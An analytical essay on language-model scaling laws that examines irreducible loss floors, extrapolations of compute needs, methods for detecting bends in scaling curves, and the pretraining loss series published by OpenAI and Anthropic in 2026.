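To show how poor the returns are, Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss and finds that compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th and parameters as the 13th. He adds that computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they regard as tractable. If accuracy is instead the reciprocal of the gap, the power for compute falls to 5.6 under the corrected law and 6.5 under the original one. Both are still well above 3, so his conclusion holds for compute in a milder form. It doesn't hold for data and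 parameters taken separately, because their powers under the corrected law are 2.7 and 2.9.

The choice of measure also explains part of the paradox in the essay's title. Ord notes that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 multiplied compute by about 70 and produced an easily noticeable leap, although the loss hardly changed. The table below applies the corrected law to his compute figures, as if every run had been compute-optimal.

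| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted total loss (nats) | Predicted gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 × 10^21 | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.90 | 0.084 |
| Worked example | 10^27 | 1.86 | 0.042 |

The total loss falls by 9%, then 5%, then 2%, while the gap roughly halves each time. So the noticeable leaps correspond to halvings of the gap, and the 10^27 FLOP run would roughly halve it again. These losses are predicted by a formula, not measured, and three models are too few to establish how much difference a user notices when the gap halves. Still, the pattern suggests that 70-fold increases in compute improved the models more than the drops in total loss imply.

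Ord's reading of the Chinchilla chart is less convincing. The chart shows the lowest loss Hoffmann and colleagues reached at each level of compute, and on logarithmic axes the curve flattens to the right. The total loss flattens like this even when the gap follows an exact power law. Under the corrected law, the slope of the total loss goes from −0.086 at 10^18 FLOP to −0.027 at 10^22. Ord concludes from the flattening that the curve is not a power law and that the required compute grows even faster than a polynomial. This is true of the total loss, because the compute needed to approach the floor grows without limit, but it doesn't follow that the gap is closing more slowly than a power law.

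A real bend could be hidden in the same curve. Hoffmann and colleagues mention slight curvature in the frontier. They also found that the best model size grew more slowly at larger budgets, but that concerns how to split the compute. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, cite evidence that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than expected. To tell a bend from the effect of the floor, one has to subtract the floor first.

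OpenAI published graphs in which its compute and revenue both tripled each year, and suggested that compute drives revenue. Ord replies in the discussion thread that revenue would then have to rise with compute to a power very close to 1, which would be a strange coincidence when the exponent for loss is 0.05. His objection is nearly as strong if that exponent is 0.178. He also allows that a model's practical benefits may grow much faster than any technical measure of its quality, which is consistent with the calculation of the gap.

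### Two extrapolations from 2020

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen did a similar calculation in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He used a formula relating loss to compute, with an exponent of 0.048 and no term for irreducible loss. It gave GPT-3 a loss of 1.73 nats and predicted 1.24 for a successor trained with a thousand times the compute.

Branwen then estimated how much compute it would take to reach human performance, calling the extrapolation irresponsible. The human level came mainly from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, on which GPT-3 seemed to make about twice the error of a person. Branwen therefore set the human loss on web text at half of GPT-3's, or 0.86 nats, and solved the formula for compute, getting 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. Ord made essentially the same calculation almost five years later.

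The essay gives two dates for training such a model. Someone could do it in 2027 if the compute of the largest runs kept doubling every 3.4 months. If developers instead waited for better hardware and algorithms to make it cheap, the cost would fall from about $10 trillion in 2020 to $1 billion in 2038. Branwen remarked that most people expected the faster trend to break down, and it did. Ord quotes Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grew about fourfold a year, or one doubling every six months. At that rate, a 2.2-million-fold increase would take ten and a half years and arrive around the end of 2030.

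The loss targets held up less well than the dates. Both 1.24 and 0.86 nats are far below the Chinchilla floors, and the difference in text is unlikely to explain so large a gap. People can't get below the floor either, so a human loss of 0.86 and a floor of about 1.7 cannot both be right for the same text. The essay also gives a second human benchmark of 0.7 bits per character, or roughly 2.3 nats per token. By that measure, GPT-3 already predicted text better than people did.

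Branwen's qualitative forecast, that larger models would keep improving, has held up much better. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, Branwen reported that the scaling curves had not bent. According to a later note in that essay, its most important wrong prediction was that large technology firms would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly.

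In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden estimated more carefully how much compute would bring models close to the best possible scores on the benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper, which cover translation, reading comprehension, common sense, arithmetic and other tasks. Finnveden plotted accuracy against loss for eight models, extended the trends with straight lines and S-curves, and used a scaling law to convert each loss into compute.

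For that last step, Finnveden chose Kaplan's law for parameters and data over the simpler law for compute, because the two conflict at large scale. Under the chosen law, training compute grows as model size to the power 1.74, so the total loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.044, below Ord's 0.05.

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion, and that five or six orders would more likely than not be enough. Starting from GPT-3, that is 3 × 10^26 to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Finnveden estimated that the larger runs would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion in 2020 prices, but expected better software and hardware to reduce this to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

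GPT-4, with about 70 times the compute of GPT-3, provided an early check of the method. OpenAI published comparable results for only four of the benchmarks, and GPT-4's average score on them was close to the trend's prediction. It did better than expected on school science questions, and worse on a test of what pronouns refer to and on reading comprehension with arithmetic. This is weak evidence for the method, because the benchmarks were few and models were already close to the maximum score on them.

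Finnveden's prediction may have held up because it didn't rely much on the absolute loss. Finnveden recognised that the loss would have to level off above zero, but expected benchmark scores to keep improving with compute even then, and thought the steadier relationship would be between the reducible loss and the reducible benchmark error. Branwen's calculation needed the loss itself to reach a particular value, so it failed when that value turned out to be below the irreducible loss.

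### Mistakes that change the answer

Halving the total loss instead of the gap is the most expensive mistake, as Ord's million shows. Several others are easier to miss.

Many people confuse bits with nats. *On AI Scaling* takes the corrected floor of 1.82 to mean that an ideal system could compress web text to 1.82 bits per token, but the floor is 1.82 nats, or 2.6 bits. Branwen made the opposite mistake by comparing GPT-2's loss of 3.3 bits with GPT-3's 1.73 nats, which made the loss seem to have halved. GPT-2's loss was 2.3 nats, close to the 2.2 that Finnveden gives for a model of that size, so the fall to 1.73 was only about 25%.

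The compute needed to halve the gap is the same in nats or bits, because it depends only on a ratio. Subtracting or comparing figures in different units, however, causes errors. A loss of 1.86 nats is 2.68 bits, and subtracting a floor of 1.82 nats from the figure in bits gives a gap of 0.86 instead of 0.042. Anyone who used that gap to calculate the compute needed to reach a fixed target in nats would add more than four halvings, or seven orders of magnitude of compute, to the estimate.

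Another mistake is to use the exponent for parameters, α, as the exponent for compute, because α describes only how the size term shrinks as the model grows. Using α = 0.348 this way gives 7.3 times the compute for halving the gap, instead of 49. If a developer starts from the compute-optimal 10^27 FLOP run and enlarges only the model, the data term stays at 0.0203 nats, 49% of the original gap. Reaching target A would then take about 40,000 times the compute, and no model, however large, would reach target B or C.

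Measured slopes can also be too shallow. OpenAI trained all eight models in the GPT-3 paper on the same 300 billion tokens. By the standards of the time, that was far more than the small models needed and barely enough for the largest. Finnveden points out that the small models therefore look too good when scores are plotted against size, and the plot underestimates how much scale helps when data grows too. A series of models trained on the same amount of text can show how the loss depends on size, but its slope is not the compute exponent, and putting it into 2^(1/γ) gives the wrong compute multiplier for halving the gap.

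## Testing whether the curve bends or breaks

Each halving of the gap takes the same multiple of compute only if the gap keeps shrinking with the same exponent, γ, far beyond the runs used to fit it. If γ fell from 0.178 to 0.10 at 10^28 FLOP, reducing the gap of the 10^27 FLOP run to a tenth (target B) would take 9.2 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 5.6.

Four causes flatten the curve of loss against compute in much the same way, so slower progress on a chart doesn't prove that the curve has broken.

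| Cause | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to the floor | The total loss flattens, but the gap stays on its straight line | Subtract the floor and see whether the slope still changes |
| Shortage of data | The loss levels off because fresh text is scarce or redundant | Train the same model on more fresh text |
| Poor tuning at large scale | The largest runs end with a higher loss than they could have reached | Search again for the best batch size and learning rate at that scale |
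| Change of exponent | The gap itself moves onto a line with a different slope | Rule out the other three causes, then see whether the deviation grows with more compute |

### Flattening towards a floor

The usual picture of a learning curve comes from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which divides the curve into three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With more data, its error follows a power law, and eventually the error levels off at an irreducible minimum. The researchers used about 50 years of GPU time to train models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of data that differed in size by a factor of 100 to 1,000 or more.

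"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" divides the learning curve into three regions. Models first have too little data to do much better than guess, then their error falls as a power law, and finally it levels off at an irreducible minimum. Image classifiers showed the first region, guessing almost at random when they had fewer than about 25 images per class. The power law appeared in every domain the paper tested. No real task reached the third region, which the paper confirmed only on toy problems.

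Some of the curves did level off, but because the small models ran out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters stopped at about 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed near the trend for longer. A plateau can be the irreducible loss only if neither a larger model nor more data lowers it.

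The curvature in the Chinchilla frontier is harder to interpret. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last third of the points on their chart of lowest loss against compute. They found that small and large models lead to different predictions, and left the matter for future work. A floor alone would produce this effect. On logarithmic axes, I drew tangents to the corrected Chinchilla curve at the centres of three equal parts of the range from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Extended to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute used for Gopher, the tangents give losses of 1.31, 1.64 and 1.86 nats, while the law itself gives 1.97. The tangents differ even though the law's gap above the floor is a straight line on these axes, so the chart of the frontier is not evidence that the gap bends.

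Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at large budgets. The loss floor, E, cannot explain this, because it is a constant and does not affect which size minimises the loss for a fixed budget. If the additive formula were exact, the best size would follow a power law whatever the value of E. The formula also fitted runs of up to 10^21 FLOP less well than larger ones. Either the exponents change somewhat with scale, or the small runs used poorly suited settings, as the later work on Kaplan's set-up would suggest.

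Yan and colleagues propose another explanation for slowing progress. For each position in a text, they count how many tokens the model scored above the one that came next. They then split the loss exactly into the entropy of these ranks, the mismatch between the ranks and the model's probabilities, and a term for the model's overall confidence. Across 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, only the entropy of the ranks followed a power law. It makes up most of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones, so the total loss falls more slowly as models grow.

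But a part of the loss that doesn't shrink with scale looks the same as a floor on the chart, so this result doesn't show that the gap bends. When Yan and colleagues pooled all the models, the entropy of the ranks fit only slightly better than the ordinary loss, with an R² of 0.86 against 0.84 on Wikipedia and 0.90 against 0.87 on C4. One of the two papers they cite for the slowdown, Kaplan's, reported no deviation from the trend at the largest scales it covered.

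### Running short of data

The conflict that Kaplan and colleagues found between their compute and data laws comes from a shortage of text. Under their allocation, the number of training tokens, D, grows only as C^0.26, where C is compute. When data is the limiting factor, the loss falls as D^(−0.095), so it can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), but under their compute law it would fall as C^(−0.05).

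Kaplan and colleagues expected the collision near 10^24 FLOP, where a model with a trillion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would have a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The rounded coefficients printed in their paper put it at about 10^25 FLOP and 1.5 nats, so its location is sensitive to rounding. They suggested that the collision might mark the point where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in its text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

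The two laws collide mostly because of how compute is split between model size and data. If tokens grow as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, then under the data law the loss can fall as C^(−0.048), almost as fast as the compute law predicts, and the two laws don't conflict at any reachable budget. The argument therefore predicts a bend only for developers who don't have enough fresh text.

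A shortage of text makes the loss floor look higher than it is. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a developer limited to 50 trillion tokens would see the loss level off at 1.84 nats, however large the model, although the true floor is 1.82. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the higher level the effective floor. In its formula, the loss for a fixed amount of data reaches the effective floor at a critical model size and rises if the model grows further, even with unlimited compute. Training on more fresh text distinguishes the two floors, because it lowers the effective floor towards the true one.

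Text can also be plentiful but redundant. In *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters to study what they call sub-scaling, where improvement slows more than the usual laws predict. A law fitted to the first 5 billion tokens matched losses well in that range but underestimated them beyond it, especially for larger models. The team grouped similar documents into clusters and measured how densely each cluster was packed. In models of 100 million and 800 million parameters, returns diminished faster on dense data, where new documents resemble those the model has already seen.

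This explanation is plausible, and it can be tested by removing near-duplicates and seeing whether the slowdown disappears. The theory is less convincing because the formula Chen and colleagues give for redundant data, taken literally, predicts that performance falls whenever data is added. The case therefore rests on the experiments.

The other cause they give is over-training. They fitted the total loss as a pure power of compute, with no floor, and the exponent fell as tokens per parameter rose to 50, then stayed close to 0.052 up to 1,700. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, which has a floor but no sub-scaling, the total loss of a model with 100 million parameters falls with a local exponent of 0.084 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.062 at 1,000. So the floor probably explains some of the decline they measured, although it doesn't explain why the decline stopped at 50. When Gadre and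 colleagues subtracted a floor, the exponent stayed almost the same between 20 and 640 tokens per parameter.

### Poor tuning of the largest runs

Large models are harder to train well, and developers can afford fewer attempts at them. Hestness and colleagues ran into this problem when their word language models began to depart from the power law at 10% of their billion-word dataset, and their character models at 2%. They took this as a sign that the settings might be wrong and searched further. For large models that had kept the settings of smaller ones, increasing the batch size and learning rate usually brought them significantly closer to the trend. The retuned word models ended up on the trend line or just above it.

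Chen and colleagues conclude that batch size and learning rate do not cause sub-scaling, because bad settings hurt a model from the start instead of slowing it later. That is true of settings that are equally bad at every scale. But settings that suit small models and get steadily worse for larger ones would make the curve appear to bend, which seems to be what Hestness and colleagues saw.

Comparing whole training curves can reveal bad settings earlier than comparing final losses. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict small images and chess moves. They fitted a floor, subtracted it from each model's loss throughout training, and divided the result by its value at the end. They also measured progress as a fraction of each model's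 training run. After this, the curves for all model sizes fell on top of one another, which they call collapse. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves differed less between model sizes than between random seeds for up to the last half of training.

The Chinchilla formula shows why this happens. In a compute-optimal run, the data term is α/β times the size term. After a fraction x of the training tokens, the gap divided by its final value is

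((α/β)·x^(−β) + 1) / (α/β + 1),

which doesn't depend on the model's size. With the corrected coefficients, every model's gap is 14% above its final value halfway through training. This treats the halfway point as the end of a shorter run, which is reasonable for a constant learning rate. Qiu and colleagues needed a separate model of training noise to explain why the curves also collapse under other schedules.

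If the wrong floor is subtracted, the sizes no longer cancel and the curves separate. Qiu and colleagues also prove that the curves can collapse in this way only if the lowest loss at each level of compute follows a power law after the same floor is subtracted. Checking whether the curves collapse therefore tests both the floor and the power law.

The collapse is also sensitive to tuning. In one experiment, scaling the training data as model size to the power 1.2, instead of the best value of 1.02, hardly changed the final losses but clearly disrupted the collapse. In another, using the same learning rate for networks of different widths separated the curves even at small sizes where the final losses were virtually identical.

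*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, a thousandfold range of compute. The models' curves roughly collapsed onto a common curve when the researchers fixed the ratio of tokens to parameters and kept the optimiser's averaging period at about the same share of training. They then trained a family called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, by the same rules. In the 1.8-billion-parameter run, a deviation from the common curve revealed a numerical fault well before the loss began to rise. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't collapse, because their token ratios and averaging periods differ.

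However, Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment without subtracting a floor, which is hard to reconcile with Qiu's result. By the corrected Chinchilla law, the loss halfway through training should be 6.8% above its final value for the smallest of those models and 2.9% above it for the largest. With the floor subtracted, these figures would be 15% and 14%. They are only a guide, because learning-rate decay changes the shape of the curves. Still, collapse without subtracting the floor seems better suited to finding faults in a training run than to showing that the gap follows a straight line.

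### A real change of exponent

If a deviation survives the other tests, the exponent itself may have changed. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, provide a formula for this, adapted from one that astrophysicists use. For loss and compute it reads

L = E + K·C^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (C/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ),

with one factor in the product for each break. Well below a break, its factor is close to 1 and the gap follows the old line. Well above it, the exponent has increased by cᵢ, which is negative if progress slows. The constant dᵢ gives the compute at which the break occurs, and fᵢ gives its width, with small values producing a sharp corner. With no breaks, the formula is the ordinary power law with a floor.

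Caballero and colleagues fitted a power law that allows breaks to small-scale results, then compared its predictions of larger-scale results with those of four simpler formulas. It gave the best predictions on 69% of the image-classification tasks, and the next most successful formula did so on 14%. On language tasks, the figures were 75% for the formula with breaks and 10% for each of the next two. This shows that breaks are common in the measures they studied, but many of those were scores on particular tasks, such as arithmetic, where performance can stay flat and then rise quickly. Caballero and colleagues note that the loss on text like the training text typically follows a power law, though not always.

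Kaplan and colleagues' curve has a small irregularity of this kind, a visible lump at about 10^15 FLOP, where the best network changes from one layer to two. They left the one-layer networks out of their fits. Breaks at larger scales may be harder to explain.

Each break adds three constants to the formula, so a law with one break has six, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that enough breaks can fit any smooth curve. A good fit therefore means little unless the formula predicts runs that were not used to fit it. The formula also cannot locate a break that lies well beyond the data. For example, if the exponent falls from 0.178 to 0.10 in a transition with f = 1, the gap at 1% of the compute where the break occurs is less than 0.1% above the old line.

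### How little a few orders of magnitude can rule out

The problem is worse than missing a future break, because a fit can also mistake a past break for a floor. Suppose that the true floor is 1.82 nats and the exponent falls from 0.178 to 0.10 around 10^20 FLOP. A developer trains five models, at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and measures their losses without any noise:

| Compute (FLOP) | True loss with the break (nats) | Loss fitted without a break (nats) |
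|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.493 | 3.493 |
| 10^19 | 2.936 | 2.933 |
| 10^20 | 2.595 | 2.600 |
| 10^21 | 2.407 | 2.402 |
| 10^22 | 2.282 | 2.284 |

The fitted curve is an ordinary power law with a floor of 2.11 nats and an exponent of 0.225. Its error is at most 0.005 nats, whereas Kaplan and colleagues estimated that random seeds alone changed the loss by about 0.02. The true gap at 10^22 FLOP is 0.47 nats, and each halving takes about a thousand times the compute. From the fitted curve, the developer would conclude that the gap is 0.17 nats and that each halving takes 22 times the compute.

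The true loss reaches the supposed floor of 2.11 nats at about 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest run, so any run bigger than that would go below the floor and reveal the mistake. A floor that looks high is therefore a reason to suspect an earlier break, especially if the exponent is also steep.

A break near or beyond the largest run changes the observed losses even less. The next table adds one break with f = 1 to the corrected Chinchilla law. The "hidden effect" column gives the largest change the break makes to the loss of any run up to 10^22 FLOP.

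| Break | Hidden effect (nats) | Gap at 10^27 FLOP (nats) | Orders of magnitude to cut that gap to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.042 | 5.6 |
| To 0.10 at 10^22 | 0.018 | 0.102 | 10.0 |
| To 0.10 at 10^24 | below 0.001 | 0.071 | 10.0 |
| To 0.10 at 10^27 | below 0.001 | 0.044 | 9.8 |
| To 0.25 at 10^24 | below 0.001 | 0.025 | 4.0 |

All five curves agree to within 0.02 nats over four orders of magnitude of data, but their estimates of the compute needed for target B range from 10^31 to 10^37 FLOP. The last row shows that the data allow a steeper curve as well as a flatter one.

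As models improve, breaks in the curve matter more and become harder to detect. If the exponent fell to 0.10 at 10^26 FLOP, the loss would exceed the old prediction by at most about 0.013 nats, at around 10^29 FLOP. The difference would then shrink because both curves approach the same floor. Yet the change would nearly double the number of orders of magnitude of compute needed to reach every target.

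### Predicting held-out runs

The best available check is to fit a law to small runs and use it to predict larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a law by how well it predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions, and inspecting the errors as well as the fitted exponent. In practice this means the following:

1. Train models over several orders of magnitude of compute on the same kind of fresh text, with the same tokeniser and context window. Tune the batch size and learning rate at each scale, and repeat some runs with different random seeds.
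2. Set aside the largest runs, preferably covering at least two orders of magnitude, and fit the floor and the exponents together on the rest.
3. Predict the held-out losses as a range, using every floor that fits nearly as well as the best one. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most existing methods give only a single curve.
4. Plot the errors against compute, both in nats and as a fraction of the predicted gap. Random scatter is harmless. An error that stays about the same in nats suggests a wrong floor, and one that keeps growing as a fraction of the gap suggests a change of exponent.
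5. If the errors show a trend, retune the largest runs and give them more fresh text before adding a break to the formula.

The choices in the second step can change the result. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each affect the law and the conclusions drawn from it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that, even if the floor is known, uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast's range the further it is from the fitted runs.

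A single bad run can badly distort an extrapolation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats the fit as a straight line through the logarithms and shows that an error in a run matters more when the run is far from the middle of the data and when the prediction is far away. With five runs spaced a factor of ten apart from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and a known floor, a 1% error in the gap of the largest run changes the predicted gap at 10^27 FLOP by 1.6%, while the same error in the middle run changes it by only 0.2%. Developers also tune their largest runs least. If poor tuning or an unlucky seed adds 0.02 nats to the loss of the largest run in this example, its gap rises by 6% and the predicted gap by about 10%.

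OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the best-known use of the method. According to the company's 2023 technical report, it fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, OpenAI predicted the final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate.

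OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute, so its accuracy is good evidence that no large break occurred in that range. It is weaker evidence against a moderate break. If the exponent had fallen from 0.178 to 0.10 halfway through the range, the corrected Chinchilla law implies that GPT-4's loss would have been only about 0.036 nats (1.9%) higher. OpenAI showed the result on a chart but did not publish the size of the error. The test also covered only code, which may scale differently from ordinary text, and it ended at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the 10^27 FLOP run.

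Several papers from 2026 report errors more precisely, though at much smaller scales. Videau and colleagues predicted the 112 runs in the Farseer grid that used the most compute from the runs that used less. Their formula, in which the benefits of size and data depend on each other, had an average error of 0.60%. The additive Chinchilla formula had an average error 3.9 times as large, and its error was highest, at 3.47%, for runs near the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Someone using the additive formula could therefore mistake its errors for a bend in the curve. This is a concern for any estimate based on the corrected Chinchilla law, because the compute figures for targets A, B and C all assume that ratio.

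*Predict before you train* (2026) has the cleanest design. It fits a law to particle-physics models trained with up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, choosing the best learning rate and seed at each of 136 combinations of size and compute. The law then predicted the losses of five later models, trained with up to 113 times as much compute, with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%. Even if a law for text were this accurate, those errors would be 0.005 and 0.012 nats at a loss of 1.86 nats, or between an eighth and a third of the gap the corrected law predicts at 10^27 FLOP.

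Predictions are less accurate when data is scarce. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and uses it to predict the losses of models with 60 million to 600 million parameters, some of which saw the same text up to 64 times. The typical error was about 8% of the total loss, compared with 5% for the runs used in the fit. The paper calls this a clean transfer, and it may well be accurate enough for deciding how often to repeat a dataset. But it is far too coarse for estimating the gap, because 8% of a loss of 1.86 nats is 0.15 nats, more than three times the gap at 10^27 FLOP.

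## What the losses published by OpenAI and Anthropic show

The fits behind the compute estimates come from research runs far smaller than 10^27 FLOP, and the leading laboratories rarely publish the losses of their own models. On 22 November 2026, however, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the losses of 13 models. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling paper, replied with his company's curve. Loss is still falling at both companies, and at OpenAI it fell much faster in 2026 than in the three years before. But the curves plot loss against time instead of compute, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its test data, so the curves are limited evidence of how much reducible loss remains.

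### OpenAI's series

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He wants developers to use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

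The figures describe base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but not yet trained to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI tested them on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It had used internal code in the same way for its 2023 forecast of GPT-4's loss. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that models trained on most of the internet have often already seen the questions in public benchmarks, or close variants, so a high score may reflect memory. Internal code avoids this problem as long as it stays private.

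OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the loss in nats per token. Perplexity is e raised to this number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The loss figures in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) gives the same values for the first three rows.

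| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Unnamed model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

All these losses are far below the Chinchilla floors of 1.69 and 1.82 nats. That doesn't show the floors are wrong, because code is more repetitive than web text, and OpenAI's tokeniser and context window also differ from Chinchilla's.

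The loss fell very unevenly across OpenAI's models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. An unreleased OpenAI model has an even lower loss.

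OpenAI's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is one of several problems that could distort the comparison. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for it. A tokeniser that splits the same code into fewer tokens leaves more to predict in each one. If the new tokeniser used 5% fewer tokens, for example, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, this would hide about 0.05 nats of real progress and make the flat years look flatter than they were.

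The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. A small test set matters less here than it would for a single measurement, because every model is tested on the same code and a difficult passage raises all their losses. But it could still favour models that happen to be better at the programming languages or libraries in the sample.

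Ord also points out that developers now emphasize code more in training. Doubling the share of code in the training data will probably lower the loss on code more than the loss on other text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the chart as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, but gives the amount of code in the training mix as an example of where future gains may come from.

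### The jump in 2026

METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, analysed the series two days after OpenAI released it, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out the unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

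A developer would get from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range that Pachocki singles out, in five to six months at the faster rate and in more than three years at the slower one. The ratio of 7.1 is fairly uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

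A straight line also describes the early years poorly. If we date GPT-3.5 to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the loss fell by 0.08 nats in the four months to GPT-4. That is a rate of 0.24 nats a year, faster than any in METR's fit. Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed over the next three years, so the rate of 0.022 averages one sharp drop and a long plateau. Release dates add to the problem because companies may hold a finished model for months and sometimes release a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

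A commenter on the forum LessWrong thinks publicly known events explain most of the jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, which dates from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's two lines meet at almost exactly that date. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research that had accumulated, and then used computing capacity it already had for several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves enough time for these runs, since outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months.

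gw doesn't claim that the story is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it. That seems right. GPT-4.5 supports it too, since OpenAI had reached roughly GPT-5.5's loss well before the supposed turning point, by training a larger model. The plateau therefore can't have been a limit on what pretraining could achieve.

Anthropic's curve offers a partial test of gw's account, because a company that never stalled should have had less catching up to do. Kaplan (2026) published the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* ten days after METR's analysis, and METR then updated its post. As Techkoll reports, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference may come from the period before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly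 flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This is what gw's account would predict. But a delay at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's curve also seems to have steepened somewhat. METR also warns that the two companies used different datasets, so the levels of their losses aren't directly comparable.

AI systems might also have begun to speed up research on pretraining itself. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Since he places the burst in the future, his forecast offers little support for the idea that AI's help with research caused the fall in early 2026.

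If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should return to a slower decline in 2027 once the backlog is gone. If research itself has become faster, the decline should continue at about 0.156 a year or steepen further. One or two more models from each company would help show which explanation is right, particularly if Anthropic's curve kept steepening.

### Why a curve against time can't show a bend against compute

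The power law relates the gap to compute and says nothing about dates. To get from one to the other, suppose that effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods and data, grows exponentially, and let r be the yearly increase in its natural logarithm. The gap, L − E, is proportional to C^(−γ), so it shrinks by a fraction γr each year, and

yearly fall in loss = γ × (L − E) × r.

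Three unknown quantities determine the slope on a chart of loss against time. If the slope increases sevenfold, r may have risen sevenfold while the exponent γ stayed the same, γ may have risen sevenfold while developers kept adding compute at the same rate, or both may have risen by smaller amounts. Only a change in γ would affect how much compute it takes to reach targets A, B and C.

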